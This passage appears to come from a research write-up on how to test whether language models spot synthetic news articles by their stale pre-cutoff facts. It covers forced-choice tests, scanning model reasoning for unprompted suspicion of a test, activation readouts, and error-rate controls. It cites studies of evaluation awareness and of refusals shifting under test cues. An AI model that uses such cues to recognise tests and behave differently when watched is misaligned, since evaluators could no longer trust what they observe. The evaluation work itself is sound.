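- Ask for a reason and count how often it names the planted fact. The model may invent the reason afterwards, so this is supporting evidence only.

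If the model calls nearly every synthetic article fabricated, as in the table above, the question cannot show whether stale facts make that answer more likely. A forced choice may be more sensitive. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, models that were told exactly one of five passages was fabricated picked the right one in 94% of cases. A tester could show the model the checked and altered versions of an article side by side and ask which one a newspaper published.

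Another method is to search the model's reasoning for doubts it raises unprompted. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used a model to scan transcripts for signs that the tested model suspected an artificial scenario. Manual review showed that all the positives for models other than Claude were false or ambiguous, so a person has to read the flagged passages.

However, a model that doesn't mention being tested doesn't necessarily believe the scenario is real. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different things. In *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, a forum post about 32,000 runs with six models, cues in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than whether the models mentioned testing in their reasoning.

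With an open model, a tester can also look at the activations. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a tool that translates activations in a model's middle layers into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In an unmodified model with eight billion parameters, these words appeared well above their usual level when the prompt contained a false fact. A tester could compare the readings for checked and altered articles to see whether planted facts raise them, without asking the model anything. Nobody appears to have tried this with news articles.

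The same experiments show that a model can go along with a statement without believing it. When the unmodified model used a false fact from its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger then trained it on thousands of invented facts to treat such statements as its own knowledge, but it still did this less readily for events dated after its cutoff. A tested model may therefore repeat a synthetic article's claims about 2029 while still treating them as claims that someone gave it.

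### Errors in real newspapers

An error makes an article look synthetic to the extent that it is more common in synthetic articles than in real ones. Real newspapers also contain mistakes, so many errors don't make an article look synthetic. In the MATS study, typing errors even made chat prompts seem more real to the models.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model assigns a 50% probability to an article being synthetic, and that 1% of real articles and 10% of synthetic ones name a former head of government as the current one. Because this error is ten times as common in synthetic articles, finding it raises the probability that the article is synthetic to 91%. A misspelled name that occurs in 5% of both kinds of article leaves the probability at 50%.

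Stale facts also form a pattern, because a generator's old facts tend to come from the period before its cutoff, while a newspaper's mistakes are mostly unrelated to each other. One article that presents a former minister as still in office could be an editor's mistake, but five articles from different newspapers that all describe the governments and products of early 2025 as current are hard to explain that way.

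The experiment can test the objection. The real articles should keep whatever errors their newspapers printed, so that the comparison includes the normal level of mistakes. The tester can also make another copy of the checked articles with ordinary slips, such as a misspelled surname or a wrong age, in the same places as the stale facts. If these slips change the model's behaviour as much as the stale facts do, the model is reacting to errors in general. If only the stale facts change its behaviour, the objection does not apply to that model.
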